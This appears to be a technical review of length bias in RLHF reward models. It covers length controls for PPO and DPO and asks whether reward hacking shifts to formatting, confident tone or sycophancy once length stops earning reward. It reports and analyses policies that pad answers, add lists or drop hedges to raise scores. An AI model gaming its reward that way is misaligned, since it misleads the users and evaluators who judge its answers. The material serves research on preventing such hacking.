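# Length and style exploits in RLHF, and whether they change form after length controls

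## How a reward model comes to favour long answers, and what it would mean for the exploit to move

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It did much to turn text predictors into chat assistants, and it mostly shapes their style, including tone, layout and length. Its best-known side effect is that models tend to write longer answers, often with little gain in content. Researchers responded with length controls, which are changes to the reward, the training or the evaluation that stop answers from getting credit for length. They then turned their attention to heavy formatting, confident tone and flattery, and some concluded that the exploit had moved from length into these habits.

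### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score that predicts these judgments. Finally, the language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert stresses that this last step works on whole responses, whereas ordinary fine-tuning works word by word. The last step can therefore easily reinforce a property of the whole response, such as its length.

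The link between verdicts and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person chooses A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time, because exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) is about 0.73. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The same formula can be used to work out the difference from people's choices. If they choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 times in 100, the best-fitting gap in scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of the longer one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

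A policy that chased the score without limit could drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Most set-ups therefore subtract a KL penalty: a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of its starting model. The policy that best balances the two has a known form. It writes each answer with a probability proportional to

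(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β).

A large β keeps the policy near its origin, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

Four ways of pushing a policy towards high scores recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy and raises the probability of those that score above a learned estimate of the prompt's usual score. A clipping rule keeps each update small. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the learned estimate with the average score of a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) explains that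 the change in the probability the policy gives an answer then serves as the reward. Best-of-N does not train the policy. It samples N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score, so it can stand in for training with less compute while staying close to the starting model.

### From a slight tilt to a rule

The comparison data favour longer answers only slightly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people judged answers to open questions; 59.6% in a set of technical answers ranked by upvotes; and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. Park and colleagues found that preferred answers in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues averaged 79.6 tokens (word pieces), against 75.7 for rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent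 but modest advantage for longer responses.

The reward models greatly amplified these leanings. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, and found averages of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for the technical answers and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model predicted human verdicts correctly 61.5% of the time, not far above the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer. The researchers also tracked the score gap for each training pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The pairs with large gaps mostly followed the rule "longer is better", and where the reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. It seems to have learned most of what it knew from a minority of easy examples.

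Optimization then amplifies the rule. A 60/40 split implies a reward gap of 0.41. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, the best policy at β = 1 writes the long answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. The share rises to 69% at β = 0.5, 98% at 0.1, and over 99.9% at 0.05. Real training stops short of this optimum, and real reward models respond to much besides length, but Park and colleagues also found that smaller values of β gave longer answers when they trained DPO models at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Their models without length controls wrote answers about twice as long as the ones people preferred, at lengths rare in the data.

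Length is also easy to change. A model that answers the same prompt several times already produces both short and long answers, so training only has to make the long ones more likely. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight WebGPT answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the longest, the average length rose from 100 to 141 tokens without any training. Correctness can't be improved this way when none of the eight answers is right. The KL penalty lets us roughly quantify this difference. For small changes to the policy, the reward it can gain through one feature at a fixed KL divergence from the starting model is proportional to the reward per unit of that feature times the feature's standard deviation in the starting model's answers, and both are high for length.

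Training can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the reward. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained one summarizer on human preferences, and its summaries doubled in length. They trained another on a reward for factual consistency, and its summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

### When a gain in score is a hack

Longer answers are a fault only when they result from reward hacking, and definitions of reward hacking use different standards. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*: optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts it as hacking only when the trained model does worse on the true reward than the model it started from, so an assistant that pads its answers but still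 improves slightly on its starting model is not hacking. Everyday usage is looser and covers any rise in the reward model's score that doesn't come with a better answer.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, no pair of rewards meets this condition unless one of them is constant. Removing length from an imperfect reward therefore cannot make it unhackable. Some other exploit is always possible in principle, and the dispute is over whether training reaches it and whether the length control has anything to do with that.

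### What counts as a move

An exploit has migrated if a length control makes the policy exploit some other feature more than it would have without the control. Testing this requires training two policies from the same starting model, with the same data, reward model and optimizer, and applying the control to only one. Comparing a policy with its starting model is not enough, because that doesn't show what would have happened without the control. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison between the two policies in its formal definition of the effect.

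Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness with no length control. In the human comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format. After training, the share was roughly 50% with three of the five reward models, and also with all five combined. If the researchers had added a length penalty and only then looked at the output, they could easily have reported that the exploit had moved from length to lists.

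The table takes 50% as the uncontrolled result and sets out, with invented figures for the controlled run, what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Lists, no length control | Lists, length control | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 50% | 70% | Fresh readers find the extra lists no improvement |
| Unmasking | 50% | 50% | Lists were just as common before anyone controlled length |
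| Overcorrection | 50% | 50% | Answers lose useful content and quality falls |
| Real preference | 50% | 70% | Fresh readers choose the answers with the extra lists |
| Change in data or developers | 50% | 50% | Lists rise only in a released version that differs in other ways |

The figures should give the share of answers that contain lists, or the density of lists within answers, because a shorter answer has room for fewer list items whatever the reward model favours.

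Fixing one shortcut can cause errors from another that was already there, not just make them easier to notice. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that relies on one sound feature and several shortcuts, which are features that predict the right label in training but not elsewhere. Each feature casts a weighted vote. Suppose the sound feature has weight 2, shortcut A has 1.5 and shortcut B has 2.5. On a case where B points the wrong way and A happens to point the right way, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, and the classifier is correct. If the training data is then edited so that A no longer predicts the label, A's weight drops to zero, the total becomes −0.5, and the classifier fails. Errors from B appear right after the fix for A, although B's weight has not changed. The parallel with RLHF is partial, because a classifier is given its inputs while a policy writes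 its own answers. Still, the example shows that a new kind of error after a fix is weak evidence that the model has started relying on a new shortcut.

A length penalty that cuts explanations and caveats makes answers worse without any new exploit, so anyone who tracks only quality can mistake overcorrection for migration. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites an earlier finding that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and perform poorly downstream. The paper aims only to ensure that extra words alone never lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one, not to make the model indifferent to length. It tests this on school mathematics problems, whose answers can be longer or shorter and still be correct. In a training run, researchers can tell overcorrection from migration by measuring features that the length control does not target. Relaxing the penalty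 in steps also helps, because under overcorrection quality should recover as the missing content returns.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that people want the long answers the policy gives them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), itself a proposal for removing length bias, concedes that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so zero correlation between length and reward may be the wrong goal. However, *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that annotators tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large, though neither tendency was strong. A reward model that learns "longer is better" from moderate differences will be wrong about the very long answers a trained policy goes on to write, so the policy can exploit that error even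 if the preference in the data was real.

Raters who had no part in training the reward model would show whether people prefer long answers or the reward model overvalues them, if they judged the policy's own answers with correctness held fixed. Existing votes are a weaker test. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs of answers from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. In each pair, the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and used at least as much formatting. These pairs can expose a reward model that scores the longer answer higher when people preferred the shorter one. They can't show how often people prefer shorter answers, because the selection keeps only cases where the shorter answer won.

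Changes in data or in developers' choices matter most for released assistants. A new version may combine a length control with new raters, new comparison data, a new system prompt and a decision to make the product warmer. Even in the laboratory, researchers must hold more constant between matched runs than it seems. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed of their initial training. Two such models picked different winners from sixteen candidate answers more than half the time. If matched runs use different reward models, the gap between them may therefore come only from the seed. Even with a shared reward model, a single run of each is weak evidence.

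### Another exploit, or the next cheapest one

People who say that exploits move often combine the claim that another exploit grows once length stops raising the reward with the stronger claim that training favours whichever remaining exploit is easiest to produce. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) come close to the stronger claim in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, when they argue that policies amplify the features that are easiest to manipulate because producing them is easier than reasoning better.

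Testing the stronger claim, that the exploit moves to whichever remaining feature raises reward most easily, requires ranking those features before applying the control. Researchers could rank them by how much reward rises when each feature increases by one standard deviation, measured across the starting model's answers. They would then check whether the top-ranked feature rises most. Without that ranking, they could claim after the fact that whichever feature rose was the easiest to exploit.

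Exploits probably don't appear one after another, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty shifts towards every rewarded feature at once. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization runs, which had no length control, both the length of the summaries and the measure of copying doubled. The researchers measured copying by the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in the summary and the source, with gaps allowed.

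The exploit could also move without the policy searching for easy substitutes for length. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already score unhedged answers well. A phrase such as "I am not certain, but" adds tokens, so the penalty rewards the policy for deleting it. Answers would then sound more confident as a by-product of the length control, even if other features were easier to exploit.

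## Experiments that take away the reward for length

Before 2023, researchers had noticed that RLHF lengthens answers, but they mostly dismissed this as a by-product of PPO. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from training came simply from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on the same three datasets: WebGPT, RLCD and Stack, the technical answers ranked by upvotes.

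### How much of the gain was length

The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each band before and after training. If training only moves answers from short bands to long ones, the overall average rises while the average within each band stays the same. On WebGPT, only 2% of the rise in reward came from higher scores within bands. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

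| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

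The win rates come from simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, that chose between two answers to each of 500 held-out prompts. The researchers caution that these annotators may themselves favour longer answers.

The length-only runs replaced the reward model with the score 1 − |length / L − 1|, where L is a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and one of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. The formula doesn't measure content, but it matched the learned reward model to within two points in every setting.

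Length alone doesn't explain the result, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-only policy's answers but won less often. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only runs also made the answers longer on those two datasets, and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition, which leaves more descriptive writing as the main way to get longer. A reward for length can therefore change other properties of an answer. Removing that reward could presumably reverse those changes or cause new ones, even if the policy hasn't found another way to exploit the reward model.

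### Restraining the optimizer

Singhal and colleagues next tried four changes to PPO. They tripled the coefficient on the KL penalty, skipped updates on answers above a length limit, rescaled rewards by their running mean and spread, and added a length penalty. On WebGPT, the first three changes each cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The judges preferred these shorter answers to those of ordinary PPO 45% to 49% of the time, so nearly halving the length made the answers only slightly worse by this measure. On Stack, the length barely changed. The length penalty worked only on RLCD. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward failed to rise during training with the penalty. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model and a lower reward than ordinary PPO.

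The band analysis gives an early, indirect check on migration, because a policy that had moved to another exploit should gain more reward within length bands. With the stronger KL penalty on WebGPT, the share of the gain within bands rose from 2% to 15%, mostly because the total gain shrank from 0.82 to 0.20. The gain within bands rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, so the policy had found almost nothing else to exploit. This is a weak test, because a KL penalty restrains every kind of change, while a control aimed only at length would leave the policy free to change in other ways.

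### A fixed penalty and a fitted curve

The simplest control aimed at length is to subtract a constant amount per token:

adjusted score = score − α × length.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this version instead of Singhal and colleagues' penalty, which scaled with the spread of rewards. They argued that cancelling the correlation with length would also require tracking how reward and length vary together, which shifts as the policy changes. A constant avoids that tracking but has to be tuned.

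Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed an alternative that doesn't require retraining the reward model. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they score a large batch of answers and fit a smooth curve of score against length. At each length, the method fits a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The calibrated score is the original score minus the curve's value at that answer's length.

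The table below applies both corrections to two answers to the same prompt. The scores and the curve are invented, but the penalty of 0.001 per character is the one Huang and colleagues tested. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

| | Short answer (600 characters) | Long answer (1,800 characters) | Predicted chance that the long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.2 | 2.0 | 69% |
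| After the fixed penalty | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 | 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 40% |
| Height of the curve at this length | 0.9 | 1.5 | |
| After subtracting the curve | 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 55% |

With the length penalty, the short answer wins. After calibration against the curve of typical scores at each length, the long answer still wins because it scores further above the typical answer of its length than the short one does, but its lead is smaller.

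Which answer wins under the penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary. Suppose a second reward model gives every answer exactly twice the score. It ranks answers in the same order, but after the penalty the short answer has 1.8 and the long one has 2.2, so the long answer wins. Calibration still picks the same answer as before, because the curve doubles along with the scores. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when using reward models to rank chatbots. The same penalty helped most of the eight reward models they examined, made one worse and had no effect on another.

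Calibration's weak point is its assumption that true quality doesn't vary with length on average. It therefore removes any real relation between length and quality along with the bias. Suppose the long answer had scored 1.7, which is 0.5 more than the short one. The curve rises by 0.6 between the two lengths, so the short answer would win by 0.1 after calibration. But if half of that rise reflects a real tendency of longer answers to be better, only 0.3 of it is bias, and the long answer should have won by 0.2.

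Huang and colleagues tested 33 public reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The average strength of the rank correlation between length and score was 0.29 originally, 0.21 after the fixed penalty and 0.02 after subtracting the curve. Applying the penalty and then the curve raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point.

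They also trained models on calibrated scores. They scored and calibrated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then used the best and worst of each five as a comparison pair for DPO. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers, by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. DPO had lowered the models' average score on eight standard benchmarks, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, and both the penalty and the curve reduced that drop.

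The researchers also replaced length with a count of headers, lists and bold phrases, and fitted a new curve to the same 33 reward models. Removing this formatting bias raised accuracy by 1.8 to 1.9 points on average. Reward models therefore seem to have overvalued formatting before any length correction, which fits unmasking better than migration. However, longer answers have more room for lists, so some of the gain may come from length. Separating the two would require testing for formatting bias after length calibration.

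### Separating length inside the reward model

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to stop the reward model from learning about length in the first place. They trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a second one with 560 million. During training, the two models' outputs were combined to predict the human verdict, which reduced the pressure on the main model to learn whatever the small one already explained. They then discarded the small model and used only the main one in PPO.

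The researchers push the small model towards simple patterns by giving it a higher learning rate and adding random noise to its input. The noise hides much of the meaning but leaves the number of tokens intact. When they scored 4,000 answers from the starting model, an ordinary reward model gave much higher scores to the longer ones, while theirs spread its scores much more evenly across lengths. The small model isn't explicitly trained to detect length, so it might also learn other shallow patterns that survive the noise, such as punctuation or line breaks. If so, this design would control several proxy features at once.

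Chen and colleagues made the separation explicit. Their reward model has two output heads on the same underlying network, a quality head and a length head. The training loss has three parts:

- a ranking loss, which makes the sum of the two heads predict the human verdicts;
- a length loss, |correlation(quality, length)| − correlation(length head, length), which pushes the quality head's correlation with length to zero and the length head's to one;
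- an orthogonality loss, which keeps the weights of the two heads pointing in unrelated directions.

The policy then trains on the quality head alone. The researchers trained this reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. Its correlation with length fell to −0.03, while its accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on test pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than guessing, on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. One possible reason is that the length loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while accuracy depends on comparing two answers to the same prompt. A model could therefore have a low length loss and still score the longer answer higher within a pair. It could also be rewarding something that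 usually comes with length, such as detail.

The researchers plotted GPT-4's scores against average answer length for many training runs and compared the best scores at each length. Policies trained on the quality head beat those trained on an ordinary reward model at nearly all lengths, even after the researchers tuned the ordinary runs further with penalties and caps on the reward. Eight college students compared the best policies at similar lengths and preferred the quality-head policies over those trained with a length penalty, by a wider margin when the answers were longer. This is one of the few human checks on any length control, but it used only 60 prompts for each comparison.

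The newest of these designs, FiMi-RM from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, combines a fitted curve with retraining. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias. They then train a small network, whose only input is an answer's length, to track the reward model's score as closely as possible. Finally, they retrain the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's output. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the small network's curve keeps up with whatever length bias remains.

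The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty doesn't match the shape of this bias, because it keeps penalizing extra length in the range where the reward model no longer rewards it. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B as a reward model and compared accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one. An ordinary reward model was right on 80.9% of the first kind and 47.6% of the second. FiMi-RM was right on 69.1% and 66.4%, and the two-head design on 76.8% and 56.7%.

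The policies also differed after DPO with verdicts from each reward model. Qwen2.5 7B wrote an average of 254 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 244 with the two-head design, 227 with the fixed penalty and 174 with FiMi-RM. The length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% with the ordinary reward model to 62.2% with FiMi-RM, while the other two controls changed it by less than a percentage point. Controls that seem similar can therefore remove very different amounts of length from the trained policy. A test for migration has to measure how much length the control removed, because a policy that is still rewarded for length has less to gain from a new exploit.

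### A length term for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues built the penalty into the training loss. They start from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and subtract α times the length of the answer. The best policy under this objective writes each answer with a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp((reward − α × length) / β).

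Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + α × length + a constant for the prompt.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels because both answers share a prompt, leaving the ordinary DPO loss with one extra term, α × (length of the preferred answer − length of the rejected answer), added to the predicted gap between the answers' rewards.

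The extra term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. At the start of training the ordinary gap is zero, so without the extra term every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose α = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The extra term is then 1, the formula gives the longer answer a 73% chance of winning, and the weight falls to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, so the policy learns most from preferences that length can't explain.

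Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Without the length term, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and the win rate peaked at that point. With the term, length stayed nearly flat and the win rate climbed throughout training. After two epochs, the policy trained with the term had a higher win rate than the one trained without it, its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence from the starting model was less than 40% as large. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a different correction to DPO, with answers 10% to 40% shorter and better performance, especially in reasoning.

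The KL figure is some evidence against migration, because a policy that had swapped length for an equally large change in some other feature would probably have stayed about as far from its starting model. However, KL divergence doesn't distinguish better content from more bullet points, and an exploit might need only a small change to the policy. Park and colleagues suggest that the controlled policy learned subtler features of quality, but they didn't identify those features. They also note that their method needs an explicit formula for whatever it penalizes, so it may not suit exploits other than length.

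Their last experiment shows that a test on a fixed audit set can miss a length bias that is still strong in the answers the policy writes. They scored the original comparison data with the reward implied by each trained policy, and found little or no correlation with length. When they scored the policies' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. This held even for policies trained with the length term.

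### Changing the comparisons

Another option is to balance each dataset by length, as Singhal and colleagues did. If the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer than the rejected one in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, balancing drops 100 of the first group. On WebGPT this took the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the researchers conclude that the bias is harder to remove there. Perhaps the preferred answers in RLCD differed in some other way that usually goes with length, and the reward model learned that instead.

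On Stack, balancing worked best. The correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the policy's average answer shrank from 203 tokens to 148. The simulated judges still preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the Stack data may contain other features that are easy to learn, but they don't say which. If the feature was correct code, the control worked as intended. But the policy may instead have learned to use code blocks or a confident opening sentence, in which case the exploit moved from length to style, and the simulated judges might well have approved of it.

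Another experiment added artificial comparisons in which a prompt's own rejected answer is preferred to a good answer written for a different prompt. Length does not predict the winner in these pairs, but they teach the reward model that an answer must address the question. This roughly halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT, to 0.35, and slightly raised the reward model's accuracy. But on RLCD, the resulting policy wrote longer answers than ordinary PPO, 112 tokens against 94.

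Shen and colleagues take a causal approach and treat length as a confounder, something that affects the verdict and also goes along with the content people are judging. The ideal remedy would be counterfactual data, the same answer written at two lengths, so that any difference in the verdict must come from length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes RRM, published in 2025, as a method that uses a causal framework to add training examples and balance the data. Clean counterfactuals are hard to make in practice because lengthening an answer means adding something to it, which may bring more detail, more hedging or another list.

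### What the runs measured besides length

| Study | Control | Average answer length | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Stronger KL penalty, WebGPT | 230 to 120 tokens | Reward within length bands, simulated preferences |
| Park and colleagues | Length term in DPO, dialogues | Roughly halved | GPT-4 win rate, KL divergence |
| *ODIN* | Two-head reward model | Compared at matched lengths | GPT-4 and student verdicts, four benchmarks |
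| Huang and colleagues | Fitted curve, then DPO | Kept close to the starting model's | Length-controlled win rate, eight benchmarks |
| *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* | Fitted network, then DPO on Qwen2.5 | 254 to 174 tokens | Win rates, tests of conversation and instruction-following |

The main results of these runs don't include the share of answers with lists, how confidently the policy states its claims, or how often it agrees with a user's mistake. Benchmarks don't measure these changes either, since a model can keep its score on multiple-choice questions while its free-form answers fill up with headings. Win rates are also ambiguous, because a policy that moved from length to formatting could gain in win rate too. Chen and colleagues observe that well-formatted, wordy but less helpful answers can fool both language models and people. Their student raters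 compared answers of similar length under guidelines that asked for directness and brevity, which makes a harmful shift to formatting less likely in that experiment. But both groups of policies had a length control, so the comparison can't show whether controlling length causes such a shift.

### When the longer answer is better

All of these methods treat the link between length and reward as at least partly an error. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that length often carries information people want. A request to explain something to a five-year-old calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic taste spicy, but a control that ignores the prompt will shorten both answers by the same rule.

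The table compares reward models trained on WebGPT with no control, with balanced data and with the two-head design, along with the paper's own adaptive method. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Failures where people chose the longer answer | Failures where people did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
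| Two heads | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Balancing and the two-head design more than doubled the failures on pairs where people chose the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by which answer people chose, not by what the prompt asked for. Some of the increase is therefore unavoidable, because a reward model that ignores length completely must lose the pairs it got right only by favoring the longer answer, whether or not the extra length was useful.

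The drop of three to four points in overall accuracy is better evidence that the controls had a real effect, but the lost accuracy may have come from recognizing useful detail or from matching annotators who were themselves swayed by length. The size of the drop also depends on the data. When Bu and colleagues tested the same reward models on Anthropic's dialogues, accuracy was 63.4% without a control, 63.3% with balancing and 63.1% with two heads. On Stack it fell from 60.7% to about 54% with either control.

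Policies trained on these reward models show that correcting for length can go too far. The starting model wrote 198 tokens on average, and PPO with the ordinary reward model raised this to 261. With balanced data, the policy wrote only 125. GPT-4o preferred its answers 25% of the time and the ordinary policy's 45% of the time, with the rest ties. The two-head policy wrote 206 tokens and roughly broke even with the ordinary policy, with 28% wins and 31% losses. GPT-4o may also favour longer answers, so these comparisons could exaggerate the harm from shortening them.

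The adaptive method keeps both heads and adds a third, which reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality + (weight for this prompt) × length score.

The researchers checked the weights with a counterfactual test on questions from four Reddit forums. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the opposite, and measured how much accuracy changed. The ordinary reward model depended heavily on length in every forum, and the two-head model depended on it much less. The adaptive model depended more on length in forums where length correlated more strongly with human ratings. Its policy wrote 228 tokens and beat the ordinary policy 37% to 28%. The gain in accuracy did not carry over to every base model. With Llama 3 8B, the ordinary reward model scored 64.5% and the adaptive one 63.3%.

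Putting length back into the reward also brings back the original exploit, at least in part. On any prompt with a large weight, a longer answer still earns a higher score, and the formula has no threshold for when an answer is long enough. Bu and colleagues note that length hacking did not appear with every model and dataset in their preliminary experiments. They suspect it depends on the combination of training data, method and architecture.

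## What the mathematics says about removing one rewarded feature

Most of the experiments above measured little besides length and overall quality, so they can't show what the policy did once extra length stopped earning reward. Lamparth and colleagues instead mathematically derive the optimal policy before and after a correction to the reward and compare the two. Their model leaves out much of real training, but it shows when another exploit should grow. That depends largely on how length varies with other features in the starting model's answers.

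### Subtracting one feature

The analysis needs a list of measurable features, such as length, verbalized confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it adds no information about an answer's average true quality once you know the prompt and the answer's other features. Length often doesn't meet this definition, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete. They treat such a feature as relevant, even if part of its effect on the reward is a bias.

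The next step is to fit the reward model's scores on an audit set with a weighted sum of the features. The weight on each feature is the reward model's linear reliance on it. The single-feature correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

corrected score = score − (reliance on length) × length.

The correction is a fixed length penalty whose coefficient is estimated rather than tuned. If the fit gives 0.3 per 100 tokens, the correction subtracts 1.2 from the score of a 400-token answer. On the audit set, the corrected score no longer relies on length, and it relies on every other feature as much as before.

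Fitting across many prompts can give the wrong coefficient. Hard questions may draw both longer answers and higher scores, so the reward model can appear to rely on length even if it ignores length when comparing answers to the same question. A policy can't exploit that pattern, because it doesn't choose its prompts. Lamparth and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and features before fitting.

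### Five possible outcomes

The comparison is between the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards, with the same starting model and β. It uses the change in average true quality and any change in the average of the other spurious features.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
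| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"Contaminated success" means that removing the length reward improved quality more than the change in the other feature reduced it. It is easy to mistake for a clean success because quality improved overall.

The definition counts a change in either direction. If a length control made answers less sycophantic without changing their quality, the table would label the result substitution, even though the policy exploits sycophancy less. Migration requires the other exploit to grow, and it can also occur under contaminated success, so it overlaps with substitution but is not the same.

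### When the other feature rises

A simple case shows how the direction is determined. Suppose length and confidence follow normal distributions in the starting model's answers, and measure both in standard deviations from their starting averages. The reward is length plus confidence, each with weight 1. Lamparth and colleagues show that the optimal policy shifts the averages without changing the spread. With two features, their formula becomes

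average confidence = (weight on confidence + correlation × weight on length) / β.

The correlation matters because a policy that favours longer answers also adopts the level of confidence they usually have. The table applies the formula with β = 1. Its numbers are illustrative, not results from the paper.

| | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward: average length | 0.5 | 1.5 |
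| Original reward: average confidence | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Without the length term: average length | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without the length term: average confidence | 1 | 1 |

If longer answers tend to be less confident, removing the length reward doubles the shift in confidence from 0.5 to 1, which is migration. If longer answers tend to be more confident, removing it reduces the shift from 1.5 to 1. The reward for confidence stays the same throughout. The shift grows in the first case because the length reward had been holding confidence down.

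Removing the length reward changes average confidence by the weight on length times the correlation between the two features, divided by β. Confidence doesn't change if it is independent of length, and its own reward weight doesn't affect the size of the change. Suppose the reward model ignores confidence, the correlation is −0.5, and the weight on length equals β. Training for length lowers average confidence from zero to −0.5, and removing the length reward brings it back to zero. A researcher who compared only the two trained policies would see confidence rise by half a standard deviation, although neither policy is exploiting it. Including the starting model in the comparison would show that confidence had only returned to its original level.

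With the positive correlation, answers stay half a standard deviation longer than the starting model's after the control, because the policy still favours confident answers and those tend to be long. Methods that try to remove all correlation between score and length, such as the two-head reward model and the fitted curve, would instead keep average length at its starting value in this example. Confidence would end at 0.75 under either correlation, up from 0.5 with the negative correlation and down from 1.5 with the positive one.

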